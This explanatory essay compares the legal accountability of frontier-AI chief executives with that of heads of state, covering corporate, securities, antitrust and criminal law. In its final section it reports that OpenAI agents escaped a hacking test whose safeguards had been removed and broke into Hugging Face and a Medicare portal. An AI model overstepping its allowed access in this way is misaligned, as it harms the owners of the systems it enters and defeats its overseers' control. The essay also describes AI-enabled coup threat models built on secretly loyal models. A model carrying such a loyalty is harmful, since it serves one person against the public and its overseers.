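# Legal accountability of AI company executives compared with heads of state

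## The two offices and the argument to be tested

Legal accountability is a person's exposure to courts, regulators and prosecutors who can enforce rules against them and penalize violations. A company's shareholders can sue its chief executive, its board can dismiss them, and prosecutors can charge them with a crime. A sitting head of state, by contrast, usually has some immunity from prosecution, can often declare an emergency, and may appoint the officials who would have to bring a case. This difference matters to the study of artificial intelligence because researchers now regard both office-holders as people who might use advanced AI to take control of a state. Anyone ranking the two must decide how much weight to give the law.

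An AI executive here means the chief executive or another top officer of a company that develops the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The comparison with heads of state comes largely from *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) for the research organisation Forethought. They name leaders of frontier (the most advanced) AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the groups most likely to stage a coup with the help of AI, and they think it could happen even in an established democracy.

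They reason that coups have always needed people, and people can refuse. Soldiers can decline to fire, and civil servants can delay or talk to the press. If AI systems and robots did that work, this check would disappear, and power would pass to whoever decides whom the systems obey. A company's leader controls how its systems are trained and who may use the strongest ones. A head of state, often the formal head of the armed forces, can insist that military AI follow that office's orders. Generals already command the forces that AI would partly replace, but they answer to military law, and as Davidson and colleagues note, armed forces rarely stage coups in mature democracies. Ranking company leaders against heads of state is harder.

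The three authors give little weight to legal exposure in drawing up their list, and they do not claim to know how many people in these positions would want to seize power. They think the most plausible case is someone who starts out wanting a moderate amount of power. This is a problem for any theory of deterrence, because a person who has not yet planned a coup has not weighed the punishment for one.

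Later writing on company leaders draws on the same report. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenarios, judges AI chief executives to be "in a good position to usurp power". The group assumes a power-hungry chief executive in its scenario and leaves readers to decide how dubious that assumption is. Hadshar has also discussed with 80,000 Hours a future in which the executives of a single AI company come to dominate the United States and then the world. This agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Hadshar co-wrote the Forethought report and the scenario's acknowledgements credit that report as a heavy influence.

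### Who counts as a head of state

In constitutional usage, a head of state does not necessarily govern. Charles III is the British head of state, but the prime minister runs the government. Germany similarly divides the roles between a federal president and a chancellor. The American president holds both roles, and a debate centred on the United States has treated the two as one. Davidson and colleagues use "head of state" for whoever holds executive power, as does Davidson in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview about the report, where "head of state", "the executive" and "the president" all refer to the same figure.

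This loose use of the term does little harm when discussing who could get control of an automated army, but more when discussing immunity. No British court can try the King, yet the police fined Boris Johnson in 2022, while he was prime minister, for breaking lockdown rules. International law, however, protects both sitting heads of state and sitting heads of government from the criminal courts of other countries. It is sensible to use the term for the person who holds a country's top executive power, and to include prime ministers wherever the law treats the two offices alike.

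### Three kinds of coup

In a military coup, the kind most people picture, officers send units to occupy important buildings and announce that the old government has fallen. Davidson's explanation of why this works comes from the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers want above all to be on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to convince each unit that the others have already accepted the result. This is why plotters capture radio stations, and why a minority of the army can succeed. Military rule does not always last. On AXRP, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where discontent became so widespread that the officers handed power back to a more democratic government.

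In a self-coup, also called an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on that office. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century and, on most accounts, an authoritarian state by 2020. Its leaders gradually filled the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changed the law to centralise power. Observers struggle to name the day such a coup took place, and at most stages the leader can cite a statute or a majority vote as authority for the next step.

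A corporate coup, in which a company's leaders seize state power, has few precedents. In 1911 Samuel Zemurray, who owned an American fruit company in Central America, paid for the armed expedition that helped return Manuel Bonilla to the presidency of Honduras. Even then, a rich foreign firm was installing a friendly ruler in a poor country, and Zemurray did not try to govern Honduras himself. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take power. He attributes this to the need for soldiers, who are loyal to the law, and to armies buying from several suppliers, who would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. Buying from several suppliers would offer less protection if only one, two or three companies had the most powerful AI and their systems designed everyone's weapons.

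The company route depends heavily on secret loyalty. An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its users or the public but works for one person. A chief executive could order one generation of systems to build this loyalty into the next, which would pass it on until secretly loyal systems were running military equipment.

Davidson thinks the need for secrecy makes the company's task technically harder. A president can openly demand obedient military AI and describe it as the ordinary chain of command. A company has to deceive its own staff, outside testers and the armed forces, and keep deceiving them. Davidson imagines someone inventing a new test five years later, running it on a stored copy of the model, and exposing the scheme. But the company has the strongest systems from the start, whereas a government would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get exclusive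 use of them. Davidson does not say which route is more likely. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10 per cent, a figure he calls "very made up", and does not divide it between the two routes.

### The argument in steps

The legal case for ranking AI executives below heads of state goes like this:

1. Courts, regulators and prosecutors can act against AI executives.
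2. Heads of state have a large measure of protection from all of them.
3. Exposure to legal action either deters a person from seizing power or takes away the means of doing it.
4. Therefore AI executives are less likely than heads of state to seize power.

Step 1 requires a rule that forbids the relevant conduct and somebody able to enforce it. Statutes that plainly cover the conduct would support it, as would cases in which a board or a court removed a powerful chief executive who wanted to stay. Gaps in the statutes and executives who control their own boards would count against it. There may be a large gap in the law where coverage matters most. Davidson and colleagues give inserting a secret loyalty as an example of an act that could enable a coup without being technically illegal, and Davidson told AXRP that in practice AI chief executives face few effective checks. Neither remark comes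 with a survey of the law, so they are reasons to examine step 1 closely but not yet to reject it.

Rulings that bar the prosecution of a leader would support step 2, as would cases of leaders who shut down investigations into themselves. Convictions of leaders would undermine it, especially convictions of leaders still in office. Convictions after a leader has left office would count against it less strongly, since immunity that ends with the office still leaves a leader with something to fear (and perhaps with a reason never to leave). A leader also needs no immunity for preparations that break no law. Davidson thinks it might be completely legal, under current American law, to program military robots to follow the commander in chief, although he adds that the claim would be weak given the evident purpose of the Constitution.

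Step 3 combines two mechanisms, deterrence and disabling, that call for different evidence. Deterrence works through fear, so the evidence for it would be people in comparable positions who gave up a plan because of what a court might do to them. Plotters who expect to win have less to fear, because they would control the prosecutors once they took the state. Disabling means cutting off a person's access to the systems the plan requires, as when a board dismisses them or a judge orders their arrest. This can work even if the person is not afraid, but it has to happen before the seizure is complete. Legal proceedings that take two years would not stop a seizure that takes two months.

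Exposure to law may also backfire. Davidson and colleagues expect that chief executives might demand unmonitored use of their companies' strongest models, and might justify this partly as a way to reduce legal liability. The threat of litigation would then have helped deprive investigators of the records they need. More generally, an executive who fears prosecution has a motive to attempt a coup by hidden means rather than open ones, in which case the law would change the method of the coup without making it any less likely.

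Step 4 follows from the other three only if no other difference between the two offices outweighs the legal one. An executive with sole control of systems far beyond anyone else's might be the more likely candidate despite the law, and a president who badly wants power might be more likely for reasons unrelated to immunity. Self-coups are fairly common and corporate coups are almost unknown, but that record cannot show that the law held executives back, because it comes from a period in which companies had no soldiers and so lacked the means. The conclusion that executives are "less likely than a head of state" is also only a comparison, and it could be true while the risk from executives remained high.

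### Law, politics and timing

Heads of state are accountable politically as well as legally. Voters can remove them, a legislature can impeach them, and people may stop carrying out a government's orders if it loses public consent. Political accountability does not require proof that anyone broke a rule. American impeachment has features of both kinds. The Senate holds a trial, but it can impose only removal and disqualification from office, and any criminal punishment is left to the ordinary courts.

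An AI executive faces very little of this political accountability. Nobody outside the company votes on who runs it, no law limits how long a chief executive may serve, and the nearest equivalents are customers who leave and employees who resign. Comparing only legal accountability will therefore make heads of state look freer than they are. This difference may not last. Davidson and colleagues argue that a government able to raise most of its revenue by taxing AI projects would depend less on its citizens, much as oil revenue has made some governments less answerable. They also argue that strikes would lose their force once AI could do the strikers' work. Both changes would weaken political accountability without changing the law.

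Some legal powers stop an act beforehand, as when a regulator withholds a licence or a judge issues an injunction. Others punish it afterwards with damages, fines or prison. Conspiracy offences fall between the two, because police can arrest the conspirators before they carry out the plan. For most crimes, a delay in punishment makes little difference because the courts will still be there the following year. A successful coup is the exception. Davidson and colleagues think that leaders who took power with AI could use it to stay in power indefinitely, and such a government would never put them on trial, so punishment after the event can reach only those whose coups fail.

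### Four questions about any legal power

How effective a legal power is against a person depends on who can use it, how soon they can act, what sanction they can impose, and whether the person can stop them.

Suppose the chief executive of a large American bank is accused of lending its money to shell companies she secretly owns. Several parties can act without one another's permission. The board can dismiss her, shareholders can sue, and the bank's federal supervisor can bring proceedings against her personally. The Securities and Exchange Commission can do the same if she misled investors, and the Department of Justice can prosecute.

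They move at different speeds. The board can act the same day. The supervisor can suspend her as soon as it serves written notice, if it finds this necessary to protect the bank or its depositors. The lawsuits and the prosecution will probably take years, and prosecutors have ten years to bring bank fraud charges.

The possible sanctions are the loss of her job, money penalties, a ban from the banking industry, a fine of up to $1 million, and up to 30 years in prison.

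She can contest all of this, but only as a party to the proceedings. She has ten days to ask a federal court to lift the suspension, she can pay for excellent lawyers, and she may have friends on the board. She cannot dismiss the prosecutor or pardon herself. A president could pardon her, but the shareholders' suits would continue.

Most of the speed in this example comes from the banking supervisor's power, and American law gives no regulator a comparable power over AI companies. If the head of an AI company faced the same accusation, the board could still dismiss her that afternoon, but no government official could suspend her without first going to court.

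## Company and securities law: who can sue or remove an AI chief executive

Under Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, a board can dismiss a chief executive at any time and for any reason, and the executive can demand only the severance in the contract. Suing a chief executive is harder because the plaintiff has to show that the executive broke a duty, and company law imposes few duties. The main ones are fiduciary duties, the obligations of people who manage property for someone else.

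### Care, loyalty and oversight

Directors and officers owe their company duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they make a decision, and Delaware courts find a breach only in cases of gross negligence. The courts also apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that the decision-makers informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the plaintiff rebuts that presumption, the judge will not consider whether the decision was wise. A chief executive could therefore spend $100 billion on data centres that turn out to be useless without being liable for the loss, provided she had studied the forecasts and acted in good faith.

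Executives also owe the company a duty of loyalty, which is stricter than the duty of care. They may not use the company's property, information or opportunities for themselves. An executive who stands to gain personally from a deal can lose the protection of the business judgment rule and have to prove that the terms were fair.

An executive can also be disloyal by ignoring lawbreaking at the company. In 1996 Delaware's Court of Chancery, where judges decide company cases without a jury, approved the settlement of a suit against the directors of Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into its payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings lawbreaking to their attention. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court turned this duty into a test, under which directors are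 liable if they set up no reporting system or consciously ignored the one they had. Allen thought this was perhaps the hardest claim in company law for a plaintiff to win. Plaintiffs do best where lives are at stake. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no regular way of hearing about food safety.

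In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers owe the same oversight duty as directors. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, McDonald's former head of human resources, of ignoring sexual harassment across the company. Laster reasoned that a chief executive's duty covers the whole business, while most other officers are responsible for their own departments. Model safety could plausibly matter as much to an AI company as food safety did to Blue Bell, but courts have not yet tested the analogy.

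In a 2011 ruling on Massey Energy, a coal company that had lost 29 miners in an explosion the year before, Leo Strine of the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that a manager who knowingly makes the company break the law is disloyal to it, even if he expects the company to profit.

Davidson and colleagues noted that inserting a secret loyalty might break no law, and these rules fill part of that gap. An executive who trains the company's models to obey her personally has taken its most valuable asset for private use. A Delaware judge could call that disloyal without an AI statute, but someone with the right to sue has to discover it first.

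### Why executives seldom pay

The company holds the claim, so its board decides whether to pursue it. A shareholder can sue in the company's name through a derivative suit. The shareholder must first ask the board to act or persuade a judge that asking would be futile because too many directors are implicated or beholden to the defendant. Any damages go to the company. Employees, customers and the public cannot bring a derivative suit.

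Delaware also lets a company's charter exculpate its directors, or exempt them from paying damages for carelessness. The legislature passed this rule in 1986, a year after the Delaware Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors personally liable for approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting. Since 2022 the clause may also cover senior officers, but only against claims that shareholders bring on their own behalf, so an officer can still face a derivative suit for gross negligence. No clause can excuse disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law.

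A company may reimburse an executive who acted in good faith for legal costs and, when an outsider sues, for the settlement or judgment as well. In a derivative suit it may cover only the legal costs, because otherwise it would be paying damages to itself. Insurance can pay the rest. Policies for directors and officers usually exclude fraud, but only after a final court finding, which defendants avoid by settling. In July 2025, on the second day of trial, Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta leaders settled a derivative suit that shareholders had first brought in 2018 over the company's privacy failures. Meta received $190 million from the settlement, and Zuckerberg continued to run the company.

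Delaware's legislature made such suits harder in March 2025, fearing that companies would leave the state. Courts no longer review the fairness of a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder, other than a buyout of the remaining shareholders, if either a committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested shareholders approve it. Only a year earlier, the state's Supreme Court had required both approvals. The legislature also narrowed the records that a shareholder can inspect before suing, mostly to minutes, board presentations and similar formal documents. This seriously weakens oversight claims, because lawyers tend to build them from internal papers, and formal documents are unlikely to record an executive's secret plan.

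Some companies left Delaware anyway. Musk moved SpaceX's legal home to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge cancelled his $56 billion pay package at Tesla (the state's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025), and Tesla followed that June. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies refuse derivative suits from shareholders who own less than a set percentage of the stock, which can be as high as 3 per cent. SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion at its offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so a 3 per cent threshold there would exclude anyone with less than about $53 billion of shares. Nevada makes executives liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing lawbreaking, but an executive who plotted to seize power would be liable even under that standard. Moving to another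 state therefore changes little about what such an executive may legally do, though a move to Texas could leave almost no shareholders able to sue.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive

Two of the five companies below are public benefit corporations, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people they affect.

| Company | Legal form | Voting control | Foundation or trust | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Special role for a state attorney general |
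|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private public benefit corporation | The foundation appoints and removes directors | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The board, or the foundation by replacing it | Yes: Delaware and California oversee the foundation |
| Anthropic | Listed public benefit corporation | Seven co-founders jointly cast 50.1% on general matters | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors | The board, or the trust by replacing its majority | No |
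| Google (Alphabet) | Listed business corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half | None | The board, which Page and Brin can replace | No |
| Meta | Listed business corporation | Zuckerberg holds about 61% | None | The board in form, but Zuckerberg can replace it | No |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed Texas corporation | Musk held about four-fifths before the June 2026 listing | None | The board in form, but Musk controls its election | No |

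Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, is the easiest of the five to dismiss, because he is not one of the two founders who control the votes. Directors who dismissed Zuckerberg or Musk could expect to lose their own seats soon afterwards.

Anthropic's arrangement is the most complicated, and the company told investors that it has no direct precedent among listed companies. The co-founders vote through their own company, Founder LLC, in which each has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would need the votes of three of the other six to carry a decision. Together, the founders elect only three of the seven directors. The trust's five members, who have no financial interest in the company, choose the other four. They cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, but they can replace their four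 directors with others who will dismiss him.

This check has weak points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and need not have an independent nominating committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), it has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. Founder control can end, but not through a provision that affects a founder who wants to stay. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the founders' special share disappears after a 450-day transition, which begins if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for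 90 days in a row.

State attorneys general have a role at OpenAI because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, and American states oversee charities on the public's behalf. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed, subject to conditions, not to oppose it. The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee kept the authority to halt a model's release. An attorney general can also sue to remove the head of a charity. New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association in August 2020, and in July 2024 a judge barred its former leader, Wayne LaPierre, from any paid post there for ten years. He had kept his job through more than three years of litigation before resigning that January, just before the trial.

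Courts can move faster when asked to prevent harm. The Court of Chancery can freeze a transaction within days, and it gives priority to disputes over who validly holds office, so it would rule within weeks against an executive who refused to accept dismissal. It can also remove a director whom the shareholders would keep, but only if the director has already been convicted of a felony connected with the job or a court has already ruled that the director was disloyal.

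### The dismissal that did not last

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and he left the post the same day. Their only public explanation was that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nobody seriously disputed their authority to dismiss him. Altman held no shares in the company and had no vote that could block the decision.

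Sam Altman was back as OpenAI's chief executive within five days of his dismissal. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valuing the company at $86 billion now looked doubtful. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, signed the letter too. The directors could have held out and risked losing most of the staff, but they negotiated his return, and three of the four left the board. A law firm hired by the new directors reported in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then regained his board seat.

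The episode is evidence against the idea that a board can disable an executive by dismissing them. A board can take away a title in an afternoon, but it also needs engineers, investors and suppliers to work with the successor. This is only one case, and the directors explained themselves badly, so we should be careful about generalising from it. Staff might well have backed the board if they had learned that their chief executive was plotting against the state, but the directors would have had to tell them and provide evidence.

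Automation could make it easier or harder for a board to remove a chief executive. If AI systems did most of the engineering, the board would have less to fear from a staff walkout, but those systems might keep obeying the chief executive it had dismissed.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk later asked a court to remove Altman. He had co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, given it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in federal court, adding Microsoft as a defendant that November. He claimed OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning assets given for a public purpose into a business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The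 Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

OpenAI replied that it had never made a binding promise to remain purely a nonprofit. It also said that Musk had known about the for-profit plan, supported it, and asked for sole control.

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Plaintiffs have three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for the three counts as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. Musk testified that he grasped the full extent of the change only in 2023, but the jurors decided that he had known, or should have known, years earlier. Their verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have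 rejected it, but she adopted it immediately and dismissed every claim.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. xAI filed an appeal there over the summer in a different suit, in which it accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. xAI has lost that suit twice in the lower court.

No court has therefore decided whether Altman and Brockman misused a charity. The case is still a discouraging test of their legal exposure. Musk, one of the richest people in the world, took 21 months to get a verdict, and a donor without his money could hardly have got that far. He was also a competitor, so OpenAI's lawyers could easily portray his motives as self-interested.

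### Altman's personal investments

The trial did produce new facts about Altman's investments. Musk's lawyers submitted a list of his stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, together worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. The largest were $1.7 billion in Helion, a nuclear-fusion company, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on therapies against ageing. Some were far smaller, such as his $3.2 million stake in the chipmaker Cerebras, which had a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI. Investor.bg, relaying Reuters, reported that Altman testified he had withdrawn from both sides of Helion's 2024 agreement to supply OpenAI with energy, and that the board was to approve the final terms of a deal with Reddit, in which he then held shares. Musk's lawyer called the Reddit negotiations an obvious conflict of interest.

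A conflict of interest does not by itself breach the duty of loyalty. Altman's testimony about withdrawing is legally relevant because Delaware law protects a deal that informed, disinterested directors have approved in good faith. Whether Altman's deals qualify for that protection depends on what he told the other directors. The board's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright".

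Two political inquiries began in May 2026, after an April article in the *Wall Street Journal*. The House Oversight Committee, chaired by Republican James Comer, asked OpenAI for a briefing from a senior executive and for documents on its governance, the Hindustan Times reported. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* gives the deadline as 22 May and adds that the House committee wanted the records of an audit committee OpenAI set up after Altman's 2023 dismissal to look for conflicts of interest. Republican attorneys general, six according to the Hindustan Times and ten according to Investor.bg, separately urged the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

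The SEC declined to comment. Neither inquiry has led to any publicly known charge, penalty or finding against Altman. A larger investigation by 42 attorneys general concerns user safety, data practices and child protection, not his investments (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

### Securities law and the effect of a listing

Federal law forbids anyone to deceive investors in connection with buying or selling a security. The SEC must show that someone made a false or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would care about, and usually that the speaker knew this or was reckless about it. Shares in a private company are securities too. In March 2018 the SEC charged Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, with defrauding its investors, although its shares were never publicly traded. To settle, she agreed to pay a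 $500,000 penalty, give up her voting control of Theranos, and not serve as an officer or director of a public company for ten years. An AI executive who raised money by describing the company's models as safe and impartial, while knowing that they contained a secret loyalty, would risk a similar case.

Once a company is listed, its chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify each quarterly and annual report, including that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. An executive who knowingly certifies false accounts faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the false certification is wilful. Outsiders still learn only a limited amount about an AI company from certification, because auditors check the accounts and have no duty to examine whose instructions the models follow.

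Anthropic now has these obligations. It filed publicly for a share offering on 26 October 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Its directors and anyone who signed the offering documents can now be liable for errors in them unless they show that they investigated reasonably. The company must disclose most dealings above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, and must announce a chief executive's departure within four business days. A court can also bar an executive from office for violating the antifraud rules. Such bars cover companies that report to the SEC, so a bar would force Amodei out of his job but would leave Altman free to run OpenAI while it stayed private.

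Listing also makes Anthropic's public purpose easier to enforce. Shareholders in a private Delaware public benefit corporation must hold 2 per cent of the shares to sue over a failure to balance profit against their company's public purpose. In a listed one, $2 million of shares is enough. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, so the listing cut the required holding from roughly $22 billion to $2 million. But it gave the new shareholders much less say over who runs the company. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that its voting structure could hinder an attempt to vote out directors.

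OpenAI filed confidentially for its own offering in June 2026. A confidential filing lets SEC staff review a draft before the public sees it. By September, Altman was saying the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). A listing would make him disclose the kind of dealings that have so far come out through a lawsuit and the press.

The SEC may settle for a lighter penalty than it first seeks. On 7 August 2018 Musk said on Twitter that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. The SEC sued him on 27 September and asked the court to bar him from running any public company. Two days later it agreed to a settlement that let him remain chief executive. He gave up the chairmanship for three years and agreed to let the company vet some of his posts, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million.

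The SEC's second case against Musk ended more leniently. It alleged that he disclosed his growing stake in Twitter 11 days late in 2022 and saved about $150 million by buying shares before the price rose. In July 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved a settlement under which a trust in his name pays $1.5 million, one per cent of the alleged saving. The SEC called the penalty the largest ever in a case of its kind. Sooknanan had "significant misgivings", according to dpa-AFX's *Judge Approves SEC Settlement With Elon Musk Over Twitter Share Disclosure* (2026), and asked why the SEC had stopped seeking the money Musk allegedly gained and had settled with the trust instead of him. She wrote that it was for citizens to decide at the ballot box (the president appoints the SEC's commissioners) whether the deal was fair, as Washenko noted in *Judge approves $1.5 million SEC-Musk settlement over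 Twitter investment* (2026).

These cases concerned disclosure, and a court would surely treat a plot against the government more severely. But an executive with Musk's wealth has learned from them to expect that the regulator will impose a fine he can easily pay and leave him in control.

### Whom the duties protect

A deeper weakness is that executives owe all these duties to the company or its investors, so the public benefits only when its interests match theirs. If a chief executive secretly takes the company's models for herself, she injures the shareholders, and they have good reason to sue. But if she uses the models to gain power over the state and shares the proceeds with the company, the shareholders might become very rich. They would then have a claim only under the rule against knowing lawbreaking, and few would want to bring it.

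Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh the interests of people the company affects, but under Delaware's statute they owe those people no duty, and only shareholders may enforce this requirement. Victims also might not be compensated, since Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause damage too great for it to insure against. State officials can sue under other laws, as Alabama may after investigating OpenAI over its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, but their claims do not depend on anyone's duty to a company.

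Under company and securities law, the board, the shareholders and the SEC can act against an AI executive, and at OpenAI two attorneys general can as well. The board can act the same day, and a judge can act within days or weeks if someone asks for an injunction, but claims for damages and most SEC cases take months or years. The sanctions are dismissal, damages that insurers often cover, civil penalties and a ban on running public companies. Prison is possible only if prosecutors bring criminal charges. Zuckerberg and Musk can defeat a dismissal with their own shareholder votes, and Altman was reinstated after one without having such votes, but none of them can order a judge or the SEC to drop a case.

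## Antitrust and criminal law: what an AI executive can be charged with

Antitrust law forbids companies from restricting competition in certain ways, and some violations are crimes. In practice, American prosecutors seek prison sentences only for cartels.

### Cartels, monopolies and mergers

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Prosecutors bring criminal charges under it when competitors fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. An individual faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and a company faces a fine of up to $100 million. A court can raise either fine to twice what the conspirators gained or their victims lost. In 2020 a judge sentenced Christopher Lischewski, the former chief executive of Bumble Bee Foods, to 40 months in prison for fixing the price of canned tuna. The heads of two AI companies who secretly agreed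 on what to charge customers, or what to pay researchers, would risk the same charge.

Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolization, which means gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals instead of by offering something better. The maximum penalties are the same as under Section 1, but the Department of Justice almost always seeks a court order against the company instead of criminal charges. In 2022 it obtained its first guilty plea for attempted monopolization in decades. The defendant was a Montana paving contractor who had suggested to a competitor that they split the region, so even this case closely resembled a cartel case. Merger cases carry no prison term, because the government asks a judge to block or undo the deal.

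The US government's antitrust case against Google's search business took almost five years to produce a remedy. The Justice Department sued the company, but not its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in October 2020. After a trial in late 2023, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, largely by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 he barred exclusive contracts of this kind and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and Google had built Gemini. Both sides appealed early in 2026.

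Davidson and colleagues think the risk of an AI-enabled coup is much higher if a single project leads the field. Antitrust law does not forbid such a lead if the company earned it by building better models. European rules make little difference, because the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover but cannot fine or jail its executives, and Britain's five-year maximum prison sentence applies only to cartels.

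### How criminal law reaches the person in charge

A court can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits at work, at least partly for the company's benefit. An executive is not guilty merely because the company is. The prosecutor must usually prove what she did and what she intended or knew at the time. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge, but only if the person believes that a fact is probably true and takes active steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who suspected that her company's agents were breaking into other people's computers might meet that test if she told staff to stop keeping logs, but she would not meet it merely by failing to ask.

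An executive can also be guilty of a crime that someone else carries out. Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit an offence. Under the general federal statute, one of them must also take a step towards it, and the maximum sentence is five years. Aiding a crime means deliberately helping with it, knowing what the other person is about to do, and carries the same punishment as committing it.

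The second part of the federal law on aiding and abetting, which matters more for AI, covers anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if she performed it herself. Prosecutors use it against people who work through an innocent go-between, such as a clerk who files a document without knowing it is forged. They could argue that an AI agent is also a go-between. The executive could then be guilty even though the agent, which is not a legal person, could not be. This seems a natural reading, but the courts have not settled it.

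Food law has a narrow exception to the need for intent. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, from Philadelphia. Inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about them, and inspectors found more when they returned in 1972. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted, but he was convicted and fined $250. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. The prosecution did not have to show that he intended it.

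Courts apply this responsible-officer doctrine mostly to minor offences under public-health statutes, and the sentences are short. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two executives whose company's eggs had carried salmonella. If Congress regulated AI testing as it regulates food, the head of an AI company could be guilty of an unsafe test she knew nothing about. Congress has not passed such a law, so a prosecutor would have to use the ordinary computer-crime statute, which requires intent.

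### The intrusions by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) escaped from an OpenAI test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, OpenAI had told the agents to attempt "advanced exploitation" and had removed the usual safeguards because it intended them to stay inside an isolated environment. In June, another OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, while researching medical spending. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* that by October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity.

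The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal statute against hacking. Its broadest offence is intentionally accessing a "protected" computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Almost any machine connected to the internet counts as protected. The maximum is one year in prison, or five if the intruder acted for commercial advantage or took information worth more than $5,000. Deliberately damaging a computer by sending it code can bring ten years.

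Most of these elements would be easy to prove in the Hugging Face case. The platform had given no permission, and the agents reached five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. Intent would be harder to prove, because it has to belong to a human being. To convict an executive, a prosecutor would have to show that the executive meant the agents to enter computers that OpenAI had no right to enter. An order to hack targets inside a sealed test does not show this and, if anything, suggests that she expected the agents to stay inside the test.

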